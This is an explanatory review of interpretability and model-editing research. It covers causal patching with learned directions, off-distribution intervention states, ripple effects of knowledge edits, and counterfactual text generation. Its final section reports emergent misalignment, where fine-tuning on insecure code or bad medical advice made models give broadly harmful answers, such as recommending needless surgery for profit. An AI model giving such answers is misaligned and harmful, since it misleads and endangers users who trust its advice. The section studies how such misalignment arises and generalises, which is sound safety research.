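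When the squared error was measured against the total effect, DAS still had a larger effect than whole-state patching at most sites, because a single site doesn't normally produce the total effect. When the target was instead the effect of whole-state patching at the same site, DAS came close to matching it. An edit can also exceed the whole-state effect without training. With the name task excluded and effects summed over the sites, the average natural change and the average gradient each had slightly less effect than the whole state, but the untrained direction halfway between them had 2.11 times the whole-state effect.

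### Comparing a learned direction with the whole state

On CausalGym, a benchmark that ranks methods by the strength of their patches, the median score of DAS was two to three times that of whole-state patching. Part of the benchmark's code swapped the base and source positions in 19 of the 29 tasks, but DAS also led in every published result for the other ten. Tanyel and Ayvaz conclude that DAS leads because its patches push harder, not because it chooses a better site.

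Accuracy can also hide an edit's excess effect, since two patches that both reverse every prediction get the same score even if one shifts the output much more than the other. When whole-state patching is less accurate than the edit, accuracy may show the difference without explaining it. For example, Wu and colleagues report that DAS found the right name in attention outputs with 13% accuracy, where whole-state patching scored 0%. They interpret this as a discovery about GPT-2, but it could also be an effect that DAS created.

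Tanyel and Ayvaz recommend three steps for anyone reporting the effect of a learned direction.

1. Measure the effect of whole-state patching at the same site, with a confidence interval. Inside the network, also measure what the site adds when patched together with one other part of the sentence at that layer, and use the more favourable of the two settings.
2. Report the learned effect as a multiple of that effect. If it is clearly above 1, attribute the excess to the training objective and don't count it as stronger evidence about the site.
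3. If whole-state patching has no clear positive effect but the learned direction does, don't conclude that the network uses the site.

They also recommend repeating the patch with attention held fixed. The whole procedure needs at most five patched runs for each test pair and no further training, so there is little reason to skip it.

The comparison's reference is too low if the network uses three or more parts of the sentence together, because the check patches at most two. The comparison also measures only the size of an effect. In the three-neuron network, patching halfway between h₁ and h₂ has the same effect as patching the whole state, so the ratio is 1 and the check does not detect that the patch works entirely through the dormant neuron.

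### States that the network never produces

One could instead check whether the edited state resembles any that the network computes on ordinary inputs. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) shows that even simply exchanging coordinates between natural states can produce off-distribution states. Suppose that the natural states fill a disc of radius 1. If we take the first coordinate from (1, 0) and the second from (0, 1), we get (1, 1), which is outside the disc, 1.41 from its centre. The paper proves that for any convex set of natural states, some exchange of coordinates produces a state outside the set, unless the set is a box aligned with the axes.

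Grant and colleagues also tested three common methods on language models: adding the difference between two average states, replacing a state with a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction, and a variant of DAS that learns how many dimensions to patch. All three moved the states measurably away from the natural ones. The problem therefore isn't confined to unusually large edits, though these results don't show how often interventions in general cause it. They also point out that the shift doesn't make the methods' conclusions wrong.

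Some departures from the network's normal states are harmless. If a later matrix maps a direction to zero, moving the state along that direction doesn't change the matrix's output. If a later layer uses only the sign of a variable, an unusual positive value has the same effect as an ordinary one. But whether a departure is harmless depends on the claim being tested. Patching h₃ in the three-neuron network gives (1, 0, 5), which no input produces, since h₁ and h₃ are normally equal. This is harmless for the claim that h₃ carries the signal, because the output doesn't depend on h₁. The state (3, 2, 1) gives the same output, but using it as evidence about which neuron carries the signal would be misleading.

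Grant and colleagues call a departure pernicious when it activates a hidden pathway or changes behaviour in contexts that the researcher didn't test. In their example, a state of four numbers feeds three neurons:

n₁ = ReLU(0.75h₁ + 0.25h₂ + 0.5h₄ − 0.5)

n₂ = ReLU(h₂ − 0.5)

n₃ = ReLU(h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄)

The network outputs class A if n₁ + n₂ + n₃ is positive and class B otherwise. The natural states for A are (1, 0, 1, 0), which activates n₁, and (0, 1, 1, 0), which activates n₂. The natural states for B are (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1), which activate none of the three neurons. The class A average minus the class B average is (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5). Adding this difference to the first B state gives (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5), and the network now outputs A. However, the edited state activates only n₃, which no natural state activates, so the edit produces the expected answer without using either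 of the neurons that normally produce it.

Such an edit can also have effects that appear only later. Grant and colleagues extend the network with a third class, C, whose score rises with n₃ and with a number c that represents context. With a natural state, the network chooses C only when c exceeds 1.25, but with the edited state 0.75 is enough. A researcher who tested the edit only with values of c below 0.75 would see the predicted behaviour.

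### Training edits to stay near natural states

To reduce these departures, Grant and colleagues add a second term to the DAS loss. Suppose that a patch should produce a state in which one variable has the source's value and another has the base's. They collect natural states from inputs that have this combination of values, and average them to get a target state g. If p is the patched state, the extra loss for each pair is

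½ |p − g|² − ½ cos(p, g),

multiplied by a weight that sets its importance relative to the usual DAS loss. It therefore rewards the patched state for being close to the target and for pointing the same way.

In a language model with 7 billion parameters, small weights on this term brought the patched states closer to natural ones without lowering interchange intervention accuracy. Grant and colleagues also tested applying the loss only to the directions assigned to the variables. In simulated hidden states with two known variables, the distance between the patched and natural distributions was 0.032 with the usual DAS loss and 0.007 with this new loss alone. Accuracy was almost perfect either way, at 99.9% and 99.7%. The new loss did better when they trained the directions on one group of classes and tested them on another with different spacing, which suggests that staying near natural states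 can help a result generalise.

The method is partly circular because the researcher must say which variables the state should encode in order to choose the target. An average of natural states may also be unnatural. In the example with three neurons and two classes, the average of the two A states is (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0), which activates no neurons, so the network assigns it to B. Grant and colleagues don't present the loss as a complete solution. It discourages both harmless and pernicious departures, and they have no reliable way to tell them apart.

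### Why a short edit can still be pernicious

A patch along one direction is never longer than the natural change, because |v · u| can't exceed the length of u. Tanyel and Ayvaz point out that a learned direction can therefore activate a hidden pathway without making an unusually large change. In the network of Makelov and colleagues, the edits that use the dormant neuron are shorter than those that don't. Each of the following edits raises the output from 1 to 5.

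| Edit | Change to (h₁, h₂, h₃) | Length | Share of the effect through h₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole state | (4, 0, 4) | 5.66 | 0% |
| Along h₃ | (0, 0, 4) | 4 | 0% |
| Halfway between h₁ and h₂ | (2, 2, 0) | 2.83 | 100% |
| Shortest possible | (0, 1.6, 0.8) | 1.79 | 80% |

The search for the shortest edit favours h₂, even though h₂ never varies, because the output is twice as sensitive to h₂ as to h₃. The smallest changes to images often lie along sensitive directions in the same way. A covariance-weighted search would instead return the natural change, (4, 0, 4), because it gives an infinite penalty to any change that never occurs in the data.

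The shortest edit also passes the comparison with whole-state patching. It is the same as patching along the readout direction, which to first order always has the same effect as patching the whole state. The ratio of the two effects can therefore be 1 even when the edit works mostly through a dormant pathway.

In a real network, the length of an edit is a poor guide to how close the state is to a threshold. In the example from Grant and colleagues, the sum that feeds n₃ is exactly 0 for both natural A states, so an arbitrarily short step in the wrong direction activates n₃. Attention can also change abruptly. If a head gives a token 1% of its attention, raising that token's score by about 4.6 increases its share to roughly half. Patching the whole state may leave the score unchanged if the head does not respond to the natural change. But a patch along a direction halfway between the natural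 change and the direction that the head reads can raise the score, even though it moves the state only about 0.7 times as far.

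## Do the consequences of an edited fact change with it?

An edit that works through a pathway the network doesn't normally use can still produce the answer the researcher wanted, but it is less likely to produce the right answers to other questions. Suppose a language model works out the Eiffel Tower's country from its city. If an edit changes the city the model uses to Rome, and not just one sentence about the city, the model should now place the tower in Italy. It should still give the tower's height correctly, because the height doesn't depend on the city.

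*Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (Cohen, Biran and colleagues, 2023) defines an edit's ripple effect as the other facts that should change with it. Moving Rome to France, for instance, would also change the Colosseum's country and the language people speak in Rome. Giving the musician Prince another sibling would change much less.

### Six tests of one edit

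Cohen and colleagues built a benchmark called RippleEdits to test for ripple effects. They illustrate its six tests with an edit that adds Nicholas Carminowe to Prince's siblings.

| Test | Question after the edit | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Logical generalization | Who is a sibling of Nicholas Carminowe? | Prince |
| Compositionality I | What is the profession of Prince's sibling? | Carminowe's profession |
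| Compositionality II | Who is a sibling of the founder of Paisley Park Records? | Nicholas Carminowe |
| Subject aliasing | Who is a sibling of Prince Roger Nelson? | Nicholas Carminowe |
| Preservation | Which sibling does Prince have besides Carminowe? | Tyka Nelson |
| Relation specificity | Who is Prince's mother? | The same as before |

The benchmark contains 2,000 recent facts, 1,000 false facts about random people and things, and 1,000 false facts about popular ones. Cohen and colleagues took the entities and relations from Wikidata, a public database, and wrote question-generating rules by hand for 54 relations. Each edit has about 19 to 27 questions on average.

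They scored a method only on edits that had worked, so a wrong answer to a related question couldn't mean that the edit had failed. They also removed questions that depended on facts the model didn't know. If an edit gave someone a new parent, for example, they asked about the person's new siblings only if the model could name that parent's children.

Even with these allowances, the editing methods of 2023 did badly. Cohen and colleagues tested ROME, MEMIT and MEND, which trains a second network to compute the weight changes. Average accuracy was between 38% and 66%, depending on the model, the method and the set of facts. Accuracy on aliases was always at least 86.8%, but accuracy on logical generalization varied widely. After ROME had edited GPT-J, the model answered 53.8% of the logical generalization questions correctly for random entities and only 5.5% for popular ones.

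The edits also changed facts that they should have left alone. In GPT-2 XL, the three methods preserved only 34% to 39% of the unrelated facts about the subject that the model had gotten right before, such as who Prince's mother was. Cohen and colleagues examined 200 of ROME's failures in each of three models. Each model gave the old answer in at most 27% of its failures. In the rest, it gave a wrong new answer, produced unrelated text or wrote something like "unknown".

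High accuracy on aliases is weaker evidence than it seems, because the correct answer is the name the edit inserted. Zhang and colleagues found that ROME often makes a model give the new answer to almost any question about the subject, and a model like that would pass the alias test. Compositionality II has the same weakness. Compositionality I is a harder test because the answer is a fact about Carminowe that was not part of the edit.

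Cohen and colleagues got better results with a much simpler method, which left the weights unchanged and put the new fact in the prompt, in a sentence beginning "Imagine that". On average this beat ROME by 29 points in LLaMA and by more than 10 in GPT-NeoX. The models could therefore work out many consequences that they missed after a weight edit. But adding a sentence to the prompt isn't a small change inside the network, because later tokens can attend to it at every layer, so it may alter nearly every hidden state that follows.

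### Two kinds of two-step question

Another 2023 benchmark, MQuAKE, by Zhong and colleagues, contains questions that require chains of two to four facts, at least one of them edited. *On the Limitations of Rank-One Model Editing in Answering Multi-hop Questions* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the two-step example "Which country is the tallest building in the world located in?" The model has to identify the building as the Burj Khalifa, then recall that the Burj Khalifa is in the United Arab Emirates. The Burj Khalifa is the bridge between the two facts.

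An edit can change either fact. If it makes the Eiffel Tower the tallest building, the answer becomes France, which the model must retrieve. If it moves the Burj Khalifa to Spain, the answer becomes Spain, which the edit inserted.

Shi (2026), in *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them*, separated two-step questions whose answer is the name inserted by the edit from those where that name is only the bridge to the answer. The first kind made up 241 of the 300 two-step MQuAKE cases used to test Qwen2.5-7B, and ordinary fine-tuning got 81% to 89% of such cases right. When the inserted name was only the bridge, accuracy was about 30%, although the edited models could recall the new fact at least 97% of the time.

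The table gives accuracy on 213 questions where the inserted name was the bridge. CaKE (2025) adds practice questions about the new fact to the training text. LEGIBLE is Shi's own method.

| | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3-8B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited model, original facts | 54% | 51% | 52% |
| Fine-tuning | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| CaKE | 27% | 34% | 31% |
| AlphaEdit | 53% | 46% | 48% |
| LEGIBLE | 71% | 62% | 63% |

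The first row shows that even with their original facts, the models answered only about half of these questions when they had to respond without writing out their reasoning. So a score of 50% is no evidence that an edited fact behaves differently from an ordinary one. The filter in RippleEdits checks that a model knows the facts a question draws on, but not that it can combine them. The results from 2023 may therefore make the edits look worse than they were.

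AlphaEdit's accuracy here is close to that of the unedited models, which is surprising for a method that only edits early MLP layers. But it retained only 60% to 66% of the chains that the unedited models had answered correctly. Its accuracy was just 6% to 12% when the question didn't name the subject of the edited fact, for example when an edit moved the Burj Khalifa to Spain and the question didn't mention the building.

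### Why the smallest weight change leaves consequences out

A short calculation suggests why a small edit might not spread. Let g be the gradient, with respect to the weights, of the score for the new answer to the edited question. Let g′ be the corresponding gradient for a related question whose answer should also change. To a linear approximation, the shortest weight change that raises the first score by t is t g/|g|², and it raises the related score by

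t (g · g′) / |g|² = t cos(g, g′) |g′| / |g|.

If the two gradients have the same length and their cosine is 0.2, raising the edited answer's score by 5 raises the related answer's score by only 1. The formula has no term for whether one fact implies the other.

Requiring both scores to rise by t would make the edit longer. If the gradients are equally long and their cosine is c, the shortest such edit is √(2/(1 + c)) times as long as before, or 29% longer when c is 0.2. If a fact has nine consequences and all ten gradients are equally long and perpendicular to one another, an edit that updates everything is √10, or about 3.2, times as long as one that updates only the fact. A search for the smallest edit will leave out consequences that the network stores separately, unless the researcher includes them in the target.

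Qin, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Why Does New Knowledge Create Messy Ripple Effects in LLMs?*, measured the cosine between such gradients, computed from the original answers to the two questions. They edited GPT-2 XL and LLaMA-2-7B with ROME and MEMIT and tested them on RippleEdits. The higher the cosine, the more the related answers changed as they should, with a correlation of up to 0.85. They found no significant correlation for facts that should have stayed the same.

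As Qin and colleagues acknowledge, the correlation doesn't show that similar gradients cause edits to spread. Their data also fall into two clusters, which they think correspond to successful and unsuccessful edits. If so, some of the correlation may reflect only whether the edit worked.

Qin and colleagues' examples of failure support the idea that edits follow the geometry of the weights and not logic. After an edit made Leonardo DiCaprio a citizen of Syria, models also completed "Leonardo DiCaprio is not a citizen of" with "Syria", because the gradients for the original and negated sentences were very similar. Qin and colleagues describe their failures as low-similarity cases, but in this one the similarity was high. When asked which language DiCaprio speaks, models tended to answer "Syria" again. The edited fact's gradient was more similar to the gradient for "Syria" as an answer to this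 question than to the gradient for the correct answer, "Arabic". Between English and Chinese versions of the same fact, the cosine similarity of the gradients was mostly near zero, and edits in one language had little effect in the other.

### Edits at the wrong depth

The layer of an edit also matters, because a transformer computes its layers in order. Suppose an edit at layer 5 moves the Burj Khalifa to Spain. The question about the tallest building doesn't name the Burj Khalifa, so the network must first identify it. If that happens at layer 10, layer 5 has already run and the edit has no effect. An edit that makes the Eiffel Tower the tallest building can instead come too late. At layer 20, it may supply the new building too late for the network to look up its country. The term "hopping too late" comes from a 2024 paper by Biran and colleagues, and He and colleagues use it for this problem.

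They tested it on GPT-J with 599 two-step questions from MQuAKE. They also tried "redundant editing", which runs ROME separately at several layers of the original model and then combines all the edited matrices. The last column shows specificity, the percentage of prompts about similar subjects for which the model still preferred the true answer. This was measured in a separate test with 100 facts from CounterFact.

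| Edited layers | Fact leading to the bridge edited | Fact about the bridge edited | Average | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 28.3% | 3.9% | 16.1% | 76.3% |
| 20 | 3.3% | 10.0% | 6.7% | 65.6% |
| 5, 8, 11, 15, 17, 20 | 23.3% | 39.8% | 31.6% | 17.0% |

The single-layer results fit the explanation, since early edits worked better for the fact that leads to the bridge and late edits worked better for the fact about the bridge. But depth isn't the only reason, because edits at layer 20 also carried over poorly to reworded questions. After a layer 20 edit to the fact that leads to the bridge, the model answered a reworded one-step question about that fact only 31.7% of the time, compared with 92.5% after an edit at layer 5.

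Editing six layers raised average accuracy by 15.5 percentage points over the smaller edit, a relative improvement of 96%, but the whole gain came from questions whose answer was the name the edit had inserted. When the model had to retrieve a further fact about the new bridge entity, accuracy fell from 28.3% to 23.3%.

Even the gain from 3.9% to 39.8% is hard to interpret, because the edits also affected unrelated subjects. After six edits, the model preferred the new answer for 83% of prompts about other subjects. A model that answers "Spain" for most buildings will also answer "Spain" for the tallest one. Asking a two-step question that leads to a different building would show how much of the gain came from this spillover.

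He and colleagues found direct evidence that the inserted name was crowding out other answers. For edits to the fact that leads to the bridge, they removed the inserted name from the model's output and counted the answers that became correct. Of the answers that were correct after this removal, 55.8% had been wrong before it when six layers were edited, 29.8% when only layer 5 was edited, and 3.2% in the unedited model.

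### Editing along a circuit

Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) try to find the parts of the network that answer multi-step questions and edit only those, instead of repeating an edit at several depths. Their method, described in *Addressing the Reasoning Gap*, has three steps.

1. Write a multi-step prompt from the original facts, such as one asking for the head of state of Fernando Santos's country of citizenship. Write a second version with a different person.
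2. Estimate how much each connection between components contributes to the answer. To do this, multiply the difference in its activity between the two prompts by the gradient of the loss, averaged over points between the prompts. Keep the strongest few thousand connections.
3. Train the new fact into the model through low-rank changes to the matrices on those connections, and leave the other matrices unchanged.

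On MQuAKE questions with two to four steps, GPT-2 Large scored 50.4% after this kind of edit, compared with 35.0% after CaKE, 24.1% after low-rank fine-tuning of the whole model and 15.0% after ROME. It recalled the new fact itself more often after CaKE (71.7%) than after this kind of edit (64.9%). In the larger GPT-J, the advantage over CaKE on multi-step questions was only 3 points (59.3% against 56.3%).

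Zhao and colleagues then compared different places to train on 1,000 cases.

| Trained part of GPT-2 Large | New fact | Multi-step questions |
|---|---|---|
| Selected circuit | 73.2% | 67.7% |
| Whole model | 61.4% | 39.3% |
| MLPs only | 58.9% | 26.0% |
| Random connections | 26.4% | 15.1% |

The random connections are a poor control, because training them usually failed to insert the fact. The comparison between training only the MLPs and training the whole model is more informative. Recall of the new fact was almost the same, but its consequences followed less often when only the MLPs were trained and attention stayed fixed.

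The number of connections also mattered. With 100 to 300, recall of the fact was still about 62%, but accuracy on four-step questions dropped to about 25%. Performance levelled off at around 2,000 connections. In this experiment, an edit just large enough to insert a fact was too small to extend to its more distant consequences.

This improvement doesn't show that the network stores the fact in the circuit. Zhao and colleagues select the circuit with a multi-step prompt, so their method, unlike ROME, has information about how the model will have to use the fact. Circuits for different facts also overlapped far more than random sets of the same size, which suggests that many of the selected parts serve general functions. And since Zhao and colleagues don't report separately on questions whose answer is the inserted name, some of the improvement may come from those questions.

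### What the second step reads

Shi's experiments show more directly what goes wrong between the two steps. After an edit changed the skater Yulia Lipnitskaya's citizenship to Latvian, Qwen2.5 had to name the official language of her country. The fine-tuned version answered "Latvia", and the version trained with CaKE answered "Russian".

To test whether the second step still worked, Shi intervened at the end of the phrase that describes the bridge, "the country where Yulia Lipnitskaya holds citizenship". At one layer, Shi replaced the hidden state there with the one the *unedited* model computes for "Latvia" in the sentence "This is about Latvia". This is whole-state patching, with a value the network produces on ordinary text.

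Across the 213 questions, this raised Qwen2.5's accuracy from 21–28%, depending on the editing method, to about 55%. Accuracy rose to 35–45% in Llama-3 and 45–51% in Qwen3. Inserting the old country or an unrelated one never gave an accuracy above 20%. The second step was therefore largely intact but had been receiving the wrong input.

The hidden states are consistent with this. At layer 24 of 28, the state at the bridge was closer to the new entity than to the old one in 23% of questions before the edit and in only 38% after fine-tuning. The fine-tuned model could give the new fact, but the hidden state that later layers used still mostly represented the old one.

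LEGIBLE corrects this by adding a penalty to ordinary fine-tuning,

|h − e|² / |e|²

where h is the edited model's state at the end of a phrase such as "the country of citizenship of Yulia Lipnitskaya", and e is the unedited model's state for "Latvia". Another penalty keeps the states for a few other people where they were. With this training, the state at the bridge was closer to the new entity in every question. Putting the old entity back lowered accuracy from just over 50% to between 12% and 31%, depending on the model.

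Together, these interventions are good evidence that the state at the bridge is a causal variable for the second step. They also show that fine-tuning changed the model's answer but usually did not change the variable from which the model derives other answers, a difference that a successful edit alone does not reveal.

### Must there be a shared variable?

An edit can fail a ripple test without having missed a variable, because the network may have no single variable from which it derives both the edited fact and its consequence. The test takes the relations between facts from Wikidata, but a language model can learn "the Colosseum is in Italy" and "Rome is in Italy" from different sentences and store them separately. Even a perfect edit to Rome's country would then leave the model's answer about the Colosseum unchanged.

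This could help explain why ROME did so much worse on logical generalization for popular entities. Cohen and colleagues point out that more facts depend on popular entities, so an edit has more to change. But training text is also more likely to state those dependent facts outright, so the model has less need to derive them.

Shi found that unedited facts in the models often have the same limitation as edited ones. One test used 1,302 facts about who wrote a work, all of which Qwen2.5 could recall. The author was among the ten most likely tokens decoded from the hidden states for 78% of the facts when the prompt asked for the author directly, but for at most 0.1% when the author was only an intermediate step toward the answer.

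Shi also used LEGIBLE to retrain Qwen2.5 on facts it had already learned. The model's accuracy on two-step questions whose steps it could answer separately rose from 75% to 89%. Ordinary fine-tuning on the same sentences lowered it to 57%. LEGIBLE can therefore make a fact usable in ways the original training did not, in addition to restoring connections broken by an edit.

A ripple test therefore needs the unedited model as a comparison, preferably on the same chains of facts. If the unedited model never derives the second fact from the first, we learn little about the edit when the edited model fails to do it. If the model usually derives the second fact from the original fact but not from the new one, the edit has probably missed something that the model uses.

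### Which consequences should follow?

Philosophers study a version of this problem called belief revision, which concerns how a rational agent should change its beliefs when it learns something new. In the classical theory (Alchourrón, Gärdenfors and Makinson, 1985), an agent that has to give up beliefs to stay consistent should give up those with the least explanatory power and informational value. *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing* (Hase, Hofweber and colleagues, 2024) notes that philosophers have proposed many standards for choosing among beliefs, but none is generally accepted.

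Minimal change here means minimal change to the model's beliefs, not to its weights. An edit that changes one answer but none of its consequences may barely change the weights, yet it makes the model inconsistent.

Consistency doesn't always determine what should change, as Prince's case shows. Cohen and colleagues expect his mother to stay the same after he gains a sibling, Carminowe. However, one of the rules they describe for generating questions would give a person the same mother as their sibling, which would make Carminowe's mother Prince's mother. The edit is equally consistent with Carminowe having Prince's mother instead, or with the two sharing only a father.

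Hase and colleagues give a similar example. If we learn that Barack Obama and Justin Trudeau are compatriots, both might be American, both Canadian, or both from somewhere else. They cite Lewis's account of similarity between possible worlds, but point out that it often doesn't settle which world is closest. They also question whether a language model has one set of beliefs to revise. It might imitate the beliefs of many authors, or act more like a database whose consistency is its developers' responsibility.

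To have a definite standard, they built an artificial world in which the right degree of belief can be calculated. They generated sentences about people and things from Wikidata, with some properties depending on others. For example, a person's education affected their likely occupation. They trained a small transformer with 83 million parameters on these sentences and compared it with an ideal Bayesian agent, which calculates probabilities from the same sentences. To find the probability of an occupation, the agent adds up over every possible school:

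P(occupation | person) = Σ P(occupation | school) × P(school | person).

Suppose 60% of the new school's graduates are politicians, compared with 10% of the old school's. If the agent becomes 95% sure that someone attended the new school and 5% sure that she attended the old one, the probability that she is a politician is 0.95 × 0.6 + 0.05 × 0.1, or 57.5%.

Hase and colleagues edited the transformer with rank-one fine-tuning of its MLP matrices, and after every edit it gave the new answer about the edited fact. When the ideal agent changed its answer about a dependent property, the transformer gave the agent's new answer only 1% of the time. The transformer's answers about other subjects hardly changed.

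This is a striking failure by the Bayesian standard, but it isn't clear that the edit missed a variable. The transformer had memorised more than 90% of the facts, so it may have stored each person's occupation without connecting it to their school. The ideal agent also predicts occupations only through schools and gives no separate weight to sentences that state a person's occupation, which reflects how Hase and colleagues generated the data. A human who had read many times that someone was a Hollywood producer could reasonably still believe it after learning that she had attended a different school.

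### Writing the same text again

Benchmark questions cover only the facts that a researcher thought to check. To look for other changes, a researcher can ask what an existing text would have been if the edited model had written it. But models usually choose tokens at random according to their probabilities, so two texts may differ even when the same model wrote both.

Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues solve this in *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models* (2025) by separating the randomness from the rest of the computation. A model can sample a token by adding independent random noise to every token's score and choosing the token with the highest total. If the noise follows a Gumbel distribution, this reproduces the model's probabilities exactly. Replacing the original weights with edited ones while keeping the noise fixed then gives a counterfactual version of the text.

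Suppose the scores for "Paris" and "Rome" are 2.0 and 1.0, and the noise terms are 0.3 and 0.9. The totals are 2.3 and 1.9, so the model writes "Paris". If an edit changes the scores to 1.5 and 1.8 and the noise stays the same, the totals become 1.8 and 2.7, so the model writes "Rome".

The noise behind an existing text is unknown, but one can sample values that would have produced it. At each position, the method draws noise for the token that appears, then draws noise for every other token so that its total is lower than that of the token that appears. The result depends on assuming that the randomness takes this form. Other assumptions can give the same probabilities for ordinary text but different counterfactuals.

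The 2024 preprint of this work, *Counterfactual Generation from Language Models*, describes tests with MEMIT. One edit to GPT-2 XL changed the Louvre's location to Rome, and another changed koalas' habitat to New Zealand. Snæbjarnarson and colleagues took the first five words of 500 Wikipedia sentences, let the original model continue them, and regenerated the continuations with each edited model. These texts were unrelated to the Louvre or koalas, so an edit without side effects would have left them almost unchanged, but in the median case only about half of the text stayed the same.

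This measure exaggerates the damage because a single different token ends the match, even if it is a synonym. The texts remained very close in meaning, with a similarity score of 0.98 out of 1. Still, these changes came from editing just one fact. Steering hidden states towards honesty or a different gender changed the text more, with matches of around 30%.

Texts about the Louvre changed more, as they should, but details other than its location changed too. The median match was 23%. One original sentence described the museum as part of the Parisian art scene since 1793, while the new version described it as open to visitors for more than 2,000 years. The Louvre was in Rome in 60% of the 75 regenerated texts and still in Paris in the other 40%.

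Snæbjarnarson and colleagues also used MiMiC, which matches averages and covariances, to move the hidden states of biographies of men towards those of women. With the noise fixed, 52.2% of the regenerated biographies used only female pronouns. But in one biography, an assistant professor who had taught marketing, entrepreneurship and management now taught early childhood education. The edit was fitted to biographies of different people, and the men and women differed in profession as well as gender, so matching one group to the other could change both.

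## Can the smallest change be too broad?

Weight edits often change one fact but not its consequences. Fine-tuning can have the opposite problem, where training on one kind of question also changes a model's answers to unrelated questions. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4o to write code with security holes without mentioning them. The model then gave harmful answers to questions that had nothing to do with code. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) reports that this effect, now known as emergent misalignment, occurred in 20% of answers to eight selected questions but only 6% of answers to a set of 48 chosen in advance. The effect largely disappeared when the training data presented the same code as material for a security course.

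In *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard*, Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2026) study why fine-tuning generalises so broadly. They don't discuss minimal-change edits, so any lesson about such edits is an inference from their results. The results seem relevant because they compare two changes that both make a model give bad medical advice, and the broader change is the shorter one.

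### Making a model bad at only one thing

For each topic, GPT-4o wrote harmless questions, each with a correct answer and a subtly wrong one. Soligo and colleagues trained models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters on the wrong answers, and every model they tested became broadly misaligned. One model recommended that doctors perform unnecessary surgery to earn extra money.

Soligo, Turner and colleagues describe the comparison in a 2025 research update, *Narrow Misalignment is Hard, Emergent Misalignment is Easy*. They trained a steering vector, a rank-1 adapter and a rank-32 adapter, each at layer 24 of a 48-layer model. An adapter is a low-rank matrix that training adds to a frozen weight matrix. Training only on 6,000 examples of bad medical advice produced the general solution, which affects answers to all kinds of questions.

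To get a narrow solution, they first tried mixing in good advice from other domains. The model still became broadly misaligned when only a sixth of the data was bad advice. What worked was a penalty on changes elsewhere:

loss on bad medical advice + λ × KL divergence from the original model in other domains.

For the second term, GPT-4o rewrote the medical examples as similar ones about other subjects, such as finance. The penalty has the same role as c(d) in the search for a minimal-change edit, but it measures how much the model's predictions change on questions that should be unaffected.

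| Training data | Bad medical advice | Misaligned answers to general questions |
|---|---|---|
| Bad medical advice | about 60% | about 40% |
| Diluted 1:12 with good advice from other domains | under 5% | 0% |
| Bad medical advice, with the KL penalty | up to 65% | 0% |

So a narrow solution exists, even among steering vectors. This is surprising because a steering vector adds the same numbers to the hidden state whether the question is about medicine or money. The later layers must respond to it differently in the two cases.

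### The shorter solution is the broader one

Soligo and colleagues then multiplied each solution by a range of factors and measured the training loss at each length. The narrow solution usually had to be longer to reach its lowest loss, and that loss was still higher than the general solution's.

They also tested how well each solution survived noise, by replacing its parameters x with

x′ = √(1 − ε²) x + ε y

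where y is random noise perpendicular to x. If y is as long as x, this turns the solution without changing its length. The narrow solution's loss rose faster as ε increased. Finally, they took models that had learned the narrow solution, removed the penalty and continued training. The models reverted to the general solution.

Part of the difference in loss is to be expected because, as a commenter on the update pointed out, there is no reason to think an added penalty would improve the fit to the training data. No one searched for the shortest solution of either kind. In a November 2025 talk, Soligo acknowledged that the efficiency and stability measures lack a strong theoretical grounding, and that the team had not tested whether they predict how other models generalise.

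A made-up example shows why a short change might be broad. Suppose two weights, a and b, affect how strongly a model favours bad answers. The first multiplies a feature that has the value 2 for every question, and the second multiplies a feature that is 1 for medical questions and 0 for others. Changing the weights by a and b raises the score of a bad answer by 2a + b for a medical question and by 2a for any other. Each of these changes raises the medical score by 1:

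| Change (a, b) | Rise in other scores | Length |
|---|---|---|
| Shortest: (0.4, 0.2) | 0.8 | 0.45 |
| Fully general: (0.5, 0) | 1 | 0.5 |
| Fully narrow: (0, 1) | 0 | 1 |

The shortest change mostly alters the general feature because that feature has more influence on the medical score. If c is the cosine between the gradients of the two scores, the shortest change that leaves other questions alone is 1/√(1 − c²) times as long as the shortest change overall. Here c is 0.89 and the ratio is 2.24. When the cosine is large, an edit to one behaviour also changes others, and when it is small, an edit to a fact doesn't change what follows from that fact.

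The example also reproduces the return to the general solution. Starting from (0, 1), ordinary cross-entropy training would keep raising the medical score. Each step would be a multiple of (2, 1), which raises the other scores by four-fifths as much as the medical one. The return can therefore happen even if the narrow solution is not fragile.

Nadaf measured how far the first training step on insecure code pointed towards misaligned answers to unrelated questions. The cosine was 0.019, far above the 0.000003 for a random direction, but the first step on harmless chat had a slightly higher cosine of 0.023. Gradient overlap at the start of training therefore can't by itself explain why training on insecure code makes a model misaligned and training on harmless chat doesn't.

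### Does a narrow rule pay for its mistakes?

Another commenter on the update found it curious that a generally evil model would be better than a narrow one at giving bad *medical* advice. Turner replied that a narrow model must follow a rule such as "if the question is medical, answer badly", and will sometimes fail to recognise a medical question. Such failures greatly increase the cross-entropy loss.

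For example, suppose the general model always gives the bad answer a probability of 0.8. Its loss is −ln 0.8, or 0.22. Suppose the narrow model gives that answer a probability of 0.9 for 95% of the medical questions but 0.001 for the 5% it fails to recognise. The narrow model's average probability is higher, at 0.855, but its loss is twice as high, at 0.45.

The commenter doubted that this would happen, since models are good at recognising medical questions and could treat doubtful cases as medical without becoming evil in general. Someone else suggested that the rule need not fail outright to raise the loss. A narrow model that is only 95% sure a question about jaw pain is medical rather than dental would hedge slightly, and even slight hedging raises the loss. If so, a narrow model should be less confident in its bad advice the less medical a question seems. That would be easy to check,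 but nobody in the discussion reported doing so, and Turner presented his own explanation only as a possibility.

Either version could explain why the general solution fits the medical data better, but neither explains why bad medical advice and praise for dictators would depend on the same part of the network.

### Did training find a shared variable?

Perhaps they depend on the same part because the network already has a variable for something like "the speaker is malicious". If so, the small change revealed real structure, and the mistake was to expect a separate variable for bad medical advice. Soligo and colleagues found that misalignment directions from models trained on different datasets had cosine similarities above 0.8, and that removing one direction from the hidden states made models trained on other datasets behave better. OpenAI found an internal "misaligned persona" feature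 that controls the effect.

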